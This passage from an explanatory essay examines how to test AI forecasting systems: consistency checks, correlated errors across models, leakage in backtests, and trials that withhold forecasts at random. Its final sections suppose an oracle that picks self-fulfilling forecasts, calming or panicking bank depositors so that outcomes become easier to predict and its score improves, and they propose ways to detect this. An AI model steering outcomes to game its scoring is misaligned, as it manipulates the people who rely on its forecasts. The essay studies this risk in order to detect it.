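- The season will be severe if schools close: 20 per cent.
- The season will be severe if they stay open: 80 per cent.
- The season will be severe: 50 per cent.

The first three answers determine the fourth. The overall chance of a severe season has to be

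0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62,

so at least one of the four answers is wrong, and the ministry knows this before winter starts. It doesn't know which. Raising the last answer to 62 per cent would remove the contradiction, as would raising the chance of closure to 50 per cent. Both repairs leave the comparison between the plans alone. But lowering the 80 to about 63 would also work, and then closing schools helps much less than the oracle claimed.

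Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested ten rules of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They measured each contradiction by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. The simplest rule is that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 per cent. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model of the time, failed it on 58 per cent of one set of questions. The more badly forecasters broke a rule about conditional probabilities, the less accurate they tended to be, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. That is encouraging for a ministry, because it could run such checks on plans nobody carries out. But the sample of forecasters was small, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

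A forecaster can also easily be consistent without being accurate. One that answers 50 per cent to every question passes several of the rules. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to make them agree with each other, its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

Newer systems still make contradictory forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts from GPT-5.1 and revise them together. On 1,587 test questions, this cut measured contradictions by 82 to 90 per cent and forecasting error by 9 per cent. A language model without that training removed every contradiction but increased the error by 4 per cent. Training on outcomes may reduce both contradictions and error, since *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which such training reduced contradictions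 without targeting them.

### Several models with the same answer

A ministry could also ask several separately trained models and trust the answers on which they agree. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose five models each miss by about 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of the five misses by only about 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average misses by about 9. Yet the correlated models would look more trustworthy, because any two of them typically differ by about 6 points, compared with 14 for the independent models. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their errors could plausibly be this correlated.

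The ministry learns even less by asking one model twice. When Vivalt repeated the same requests to Astra, the forecasts changed by about 0.01 standard deviations on average, but they differed from the published results by about 0.1.

### Past events the model hasn't heard of

Developers often run backtests instead of waiting for new outcomes. They ask a model about events that have already happened but shouldn't be in its training data. This produces thousands of results in an afternoon, but it also makes mistakes easy, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) catalogued these in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

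The choice of test questions can reveal the answers. Whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100 was an open question in 2021. If a 2025 test includes it, a model can infer that the answer is no, because the testers already know the result and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10 per cent in another, had this kind of flaw.

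Search engines also leak information about later events. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, the results were full of American politics, although people had little reason to connect the date with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Even if every page were dated correctly, this could still happen if the program that ranks the pages was trained on later data. The cutoff dates that companies publish for their models aren't fully reliable either. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a meeting in mid-November when a prompt said its cutoff was November, though it may have guessed the date from earlier news.

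A little leaked information inflates a forecasting score a lot. Suppose a model without leaked information would give a 40 per cent chance to an event that did happen. Its squared error would be 0.6², or 0.36. If traces of the news in its training data move the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 per cent, the squared error falls to 0.09. That is three-quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would have given. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive this as a general rule for forecasts that leaked information pulls towards the outcome.

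Testers commonly compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, and suspect leakage if it did better on the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this safeguard doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so no outcome could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, because a model legitimately knows more about the period close to its training. Testers can instead use an outside reference, such as a similar model that can't have seen the outcomes, or look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since memorised outcomes stop there while general knowledge fades gradually.

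### Withholding forecasts at random

An oracle could pass all these checks and still favour one self-fulfilling answer over another. In the bank example, 10 per cent and 90 per cent would both come true, so an oracle that always prints 90 is accurate, and it can also be perfectly consistent. Several models trained to maximise the same score might all print 90. A backtest wouldn't reveal the preference, because nobody in the past read the answers. Reading a model's written reasoning might sometimes reveal it, but in 2026 nobody can rely on that reasoning as a full and faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

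An experiment can at least measure how seeing the forecasts affects outcomes. The oracle makes a forecast for every case, and researchers randomly choose which forecasts to show people. They then compare outcomes between the cases where the forecast was shown and those where it was withheld. Withholding forecasts at random resembles the erasures in a counterfactual oracle's training, but here it serves as a test and doesn't affect any reward.

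*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial of this kind with 15,965 hospital patients, in which an AI estimated the risk of death from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). For a randomly chosen group of patients, the doctor received the AI's report, with a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of that group died, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The benefit was mainly among patients the AI had classed as high-risk, whose death rate was about 31 per cent lower when the doctor got the warning.

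The warnings therefore helped prevent the outcomes they predicted, as intended, and this made them less accurate. Without the comparison group, a developer might conclude that the AI exaggerates and retrain it to warn less often.

Small effects need large trials. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random to find out whether they change outcomes. If a is the chance of the event in one group and b the chance in the other, they estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

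N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²].

If publishing a forecast cuts the chance of a bank run from 30 to 10 per cent, the formula gives 31 banks per group. If publishing a forecast raises the chance of a medicine shortage from 20 to 22 per cent, the formula gives about 3,200 towns per group. These sizes are optimistic, because the expected difference only just reaches the usual threshold for significance, and a trial would miss it about half the time. Doubling the sizes raises the chance of detecting the difference to about 80 per cent. The hospital trial had about 8,000 patients per group, and the formula gives about 5,900.

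Gower-Winter and Krempl tested their method on simulated effects, some added to real datasets. Their method gives predictions regardless of the facts, which would be hard to justify if the subjects were patients. Withholding a forecast is easier to justify, at least while nobody knows whether the forecast helps.

Finding an effect still doesn't show that the oracle chose its answers for that effect, since every useful forecast has some influence. To detect a preference, researchers would need cases with several self-fulfilling answers, and would need to vary which one scores best. For example, two types of bank might both have a 30 per cent chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast of either 10 or 80 per cent would make it accurate for type A, while either 20 or 90 per cent would work for type B. Under the quadratic rule, 10 scores best for type A and 90 for type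 B, because those forecasts leave the least uncertainty.

| | Runs at type A banks | Runs at type B banks |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast withheld | 30% | 30% |
| Published by an oracle that favours predictable outcomes | 10% | 90% |
| Published by an oracle that always takes the lower figure | 10% | 20% |

Both oracles are right about every bank whose forecast is published. But the first oracle's forecasts calm depositors at some banks and panic them at others, depending on which outcome is easier to predict. This can be detected only by comparing results across types, with the withheld cases as a baseline. Testing this on real banks would be irresponsible, but volunteers could play depositors with small sums in a simulated bank. Nobody appears to have published such a test of an AI forecasting system.

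Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, thinks AI forecasts probably already have a small effect on markets because customers trade on them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Mantic has also worked for the British government. A company like this couldn't measure its influence on the oil price by withholding a forecast from half its customers, because all of them face the same price. It would have to withhold forecasts on randomly chosen questions from everyone, including paying customers.
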